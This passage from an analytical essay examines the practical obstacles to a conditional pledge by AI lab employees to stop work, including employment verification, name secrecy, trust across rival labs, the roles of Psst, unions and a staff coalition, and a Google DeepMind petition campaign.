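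| Task | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Write one text | Staff at one lab insist on a clause that staff at another reject |
| Verify employment | The check alerts the employer, or lets in impostors and people who have left |
| Protect names | Someone leaks the list, steals it or obtains it through a court |
| Pay for legal advice | Advice that suits a US citizen is wrong for a visa holder or for someone in London |
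| Announce activation | Signers dispute the count, or hear of it too late to stop together |
| Support people who lose income | The money runs out, or replaces salaries but not forfeited shares |

Verification is less of an obstacle than the May author feared. Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab has built several tools for Psst, a nonprofit that gives whistleblowers legal help. The lab's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst* describes a prototype that checks that a user is on her company's network while hiding that she is contacting a Psst server. Another gives her a unique but innocent-looking message, such as a grocery list, to send from her work address. Company mail systems attach a cryptographic signature to outgoing email, so the server can confirm that the message came from a real employee account. A third confirms that LinkedIn has verified her work address, without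 collecting her name.

A pledge would need more than these tools provide. The email tools accept former employees as well as current ones, and the grocery list passes through the employer's mail system. None of the tools can distinguish people who train models from people who work in sales. The organizer also has to count each signer only once, which is harder without names.

ASML has also designed a system that keeps reports secret by encrypting each one and splitting it into fragments on separate servers, which release them only after a set number of matching reports about the same company arrive. A pledge could store names the same way, so that no single person could leak the list before activation. Someone would have to adapt the prototype to count signers at several companies at once.

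Better secrecy would lower the signing cost. Suppose the engineer with $4 million of unvested shares thinks there is a 5 percent chance that her employer will get the list of signers, and a 10 percent chance that it would then fire her. Her expected signing cost is $20,000, the figure used in the earlier examples. If the organizer cuts the chance of a leak to 1 percent, the cost falls to $4,000.

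Under the earlier assumptions, this lowers what the joint action must be worth to her from $4 million to $2.4 million if her employer would tolerate the stoppage. If she expects to be fired for stopping work, it lowers the figure only from $34 million to $32.4 million. A secure list does little to protect her after the pledge activates, when her employer can see who has stopped.

### Trust across rival companies

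A pledge that covers several labs needs an organizer whom employees at every lab trust. Someone at OpenAI can roughly judge her own colleagues' mood, but has to rely on the organizer for the number of signers at Anthropic. If that number included fake names, OpenAI's researchers might stop work while Anthropic's continued. Employees might also suspect an organizer with ties to one lab of trying to slow down its competitors.

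Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that enough employees at any one lab would trust a particular organizer, and that trust at each lab is independent of trust at the others. The chance of enough trust at all seven labs on the May list is then about 21 percent (0.8 to the seventh power). For three labs, it is 51 percent. The real odds may be better, because an organizer with a good reputation at one lab probably has one at others. But employees in San Francisco and at Alibaba are unlikely to have heard of the same organizations, let alone trust them equally.

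### Psst

Psst already does some of the organizer's work. It was founded in September 2024 and soon received start-up funding, according to its funding appeal, *Re-inventing whistleblowing as collective action*. One founder, Jennifer Gibson, is a lawyer who previously ran the whistleblower programme at The Signals Network, another support group. Psst lists whistleblowers from Uber and Boeing among its founding board members.

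In January 2025, Psst launched an online deposit box called the Safe, where technology and government workers can leave information about possible wrongdoing. According to TIME, they can ask Psst's lawyers to do nothing unless a second person reports something similar. If both agree, Psst puts them in touch. This resembles a conditional pledge with a threshold of two, except that each person can still back out after the match.

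Psst is small. *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* (Jones, 2025) reported that it had five employees, who did the matching by hand, and a network of outside lawyers who worked for free or for a share of any award. It was funded by individual donors and an unnamed private technology foundation. Psst has since advertised a roughly three-month contract for an engineer to build the next version of the Safe. If 100 people at each of seven labs signed a pledge, each of the five employees would have 140 signers to look after.

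Psst can also help people who lose income, but only in some cases. AIWI, which publishes a guide to support for AI whistleblowers, lists court fees and living expenses during legal proceedings among the costs that Psst may cover, case by case. A researcher on three months of unpaid leave would not be in legal proceedings, so this support probably wouldn't apply. AIWI also says that Psst does not focus on individual labour issues and that its lawyers are admitted in California, New York and Washington DC, so Psst would probably have to refer staff in London elsewhere.

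Psst helps people bring information to the public, and it is not publicly known to have worked on a pledge. Running one could also make it riskier for whistleblowers to contact Psst, because employers might treat any contact as a sign that someone was planning a strike.

### The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

The coalition aims to help workers hold companies to their commitments, which is closer to the aim of a pledge. The coalition began as a small experimental project, according to The Irish Times. Pamela Mishkin, who announced it, had left OpenAI, so no lab could fire her for organizing. But people at Google or Anthropic may not know her as well as her former colleagues do.

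In his November post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gave an email address for people leading the effort to organize employees. He did not name them but vouched for them as smart and trustworthy. Safety researchers who read him probably put a lot of trust in his word, but an engineer who has never heard of him would be contacting strangers. Neither account names a funder or mentions a fund for people who lose their pay.

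The organizers have good reason to stay anonymous if they still work at the labs. But anonymity also makes it harder for a potential signer to find out whether the organizers have a lawyer, how they store names, or which company they come from.

### The unions at Google

A union has members, officers and usually income from dues, so it could support a pledge longer than a few volunteers could. The Alphabet Workers Union launched in 2021 and is a branch of the Communications Workers of America, which also has a branch for video game workers. The parent union could, in principle, organize at several AI companies.

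The Alphabet union's public position on AI has mostly concerned how governments use it. The union, its parent, and the Tech Workers Coalition signed Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's joint statement, *Major worker organizations unite against dangerous AI demands*, which called for a ban on using AI for mass surveillance and autonomous killing and for Congress to stop the government from buying surveillance data from brokers. One of the coalition's core organizers, Joshua Carroll, is a product manager at Google who became politically active at work over the war in Gaza, according to KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026). The coalition wants better working conditions and a say in how technology affects the world.

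An employee whose main fear is human extinction might not feel at home in these organizations, and one who supports military work might refuse to join them. The organizations also start from a small base. Andrias writes in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* that only 1.3 percent of American workers in professional and technical services belong to a union. The usual explanation, she notes, is that well-paid technology workers identify with management. But she argues that their professional pride can also make them organize when an employer betrays what they thought their work was for. The union vote at DeepMind's UK offices, which she dates to May 2026, fits her argument.

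In the United States, a union with majority support can force an employer to bargain, but Alexander warns that this status also restricts its campaigning on issues unrelated to the workplace. No union active at Google is publicly known to have drafted a pledge to slow AI development.

### A campaign inside Google DeepMind

In early 2026, a research scientist at Google DeepMind tried to do much of an organizer's work himself. He wanted Google to refuse any Pentagon contract that allowed "all lawful use" of its AI. After he left the company, he published a long account of the effort.

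He considered a strike and a mass resignation but decided that neither would work even if he could arrange it. He guessed that Google would not care if 100 ordinary engineers quit but might listen to about ten people it could not easily replace. He then narrowed his plan to one person, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had publicly criticised the government's immigration enforcement and had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

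The scientist quickly found sympathetic colleagues. He posted about the Pentagon's demands in an internal discussion channel, and more than 125 people reacted with a heart. He understood that Google discouraged organizing in large channels, so he noted their names and wrote to them privately. He and a few friends collected about 250 signatures in a day or two for a petition asking Dean to oppose the deal.

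Several senior employees signalled that they would take a stand with Google's chief executive if Dean did. This is the closest known thing to a conditional pledge inside a frontier lab, though it was informal and depended on what one man did rather than on how many people signed.

The scientist had less success with powerful people. Dean met him for lunch and publicly signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but did not act on his suggestion to lead a new body to review military contracts. Demis Hassabis referred the scientist's 25-page proposal for such a body to senior policy staff, but the scientist says they never gave him an assessment. The scientist also asked the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI for help. Its leaders announced a poll of members at a conference but, he says, never held it.

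Google signed a deal in April but did not announce it internally, so one employee learned of it from a Signal group. He resigned soon after. An organizer might therefore be among the last to know that a company had crossed a red line.

One scientist believes the 2018 pledge obliged Dean to leave once Google signed the contract, but Dean stayed. The contract said the AI should not be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, though he points out that this wording was not binding, so people could reasonably disagree about whether the contract broke the pledge. Nobody had the job of deciding, so the more than 5,000 signers had to judge for themselves.

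His account gives only one side and leaves out most of what people told him in private. Some of them may have opposed the deal without his knowledge. But his difficulties had little to do with verifying names or writing a text. He could get hundreds of signatures on a petition within days, yet after two months no one had publicly committed to leave.

### What the letters' organizers could have done

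The teams behind the open letters had already solved some of the problems that stopped the May author. Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* reports that employees circulated "Pacing the Frontier" among themselves before its launch. The letter drew signatures from workers at nearly a dozen companies. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported it, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

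Names are easier to verify when they are public. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) lists signers by name, many with their job titles, so anyone listed falsely could object. The organizers of "We Will Not Be Divided" had to check people who wanted to stay anonymous, but still handled nearly 1,100 signatures.

Some outside groups can also work across rival labs. The nonprofit Protect Democracy put together the court brief that Dean signed, which had signers from Google and OpenAI. If the main obstacles were writing a pledge, checking signers' employment and hiding their names, any of these teams could have started one.

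The organizers of the July letter may have lacked a mandate to ask for a pledge. People signed the letter because it asked for preparation, and some of them opposed a pause. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote on the letter's website that it would help establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. He wanted the labs themselves to start designing the means of coordination. Asking employees to stop work would have gone well beyond that. If the organizers had turned the list of signers into a pledge, they could have lost many of them, along with the executives whose names had made the letter safe to sign.

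The nonprofits also had less legal protection than they would have needed. Asking the government to act is ordinary political speech, whereas a joint stoppage at rival companies raises the labour and antitrust problems already described. They would have had to find lawyers in several countries and money for people who lost their jobs.

Neither of these reasons would have prevented the July organizers from asking their signers, in confidence, whether they would stop work for three months if 100 colleagues at every lab did the same. This would have served the same purpose as the May survey and taken little effort. The organizers are not publicly known to have asked. They may have expected most people to say no, or feared that news of the question would damage the letter. Either way, a lack of interest in running a pledge explains their inaction better than a lack of technical ability.

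A pledge's organizer also has to keep the list secure for months or years, announce activation, and support people who have stopped work, which takes money and a permanent staff. The letters didn't test whether an organizer could do this, because a letter's team can disband soon after the launch. Wiblin writes that only modest effort has gone into holding AI companies to account, and that the capacity to do it still needs to be built.

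### Since September 2026

Coxon's resignation prompted new organizers to come forward, so employees now have somewhere to go for help. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander directed people who wanted to stay to the new labour organizers and people who were considering quitting to Psst. He suggested that Psst could help them threaten to quit unless they got what they wanted. If several people jointly made that threat, it would be close to a conditional pledge.

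OpenAI's October dismissals made contact with outsiders look more dangerous just as organizers were trying to win trust. Three months is also a short time to find lawyers, raise a fund and become known at several companies. The coalition's failure to open a pledge by December is therefore weak evidence that it never will.

It is also unclear whether the new organizers want a conditional pledge. Alexander suggests, among other things, that they seek protection against unfair dismissal and more openness about how companies use their computing power. An organized group could press for both without asking anyone to pledge to stop work. Its members might still come to trust one another, and each other's counts, enough to make that pledge later.
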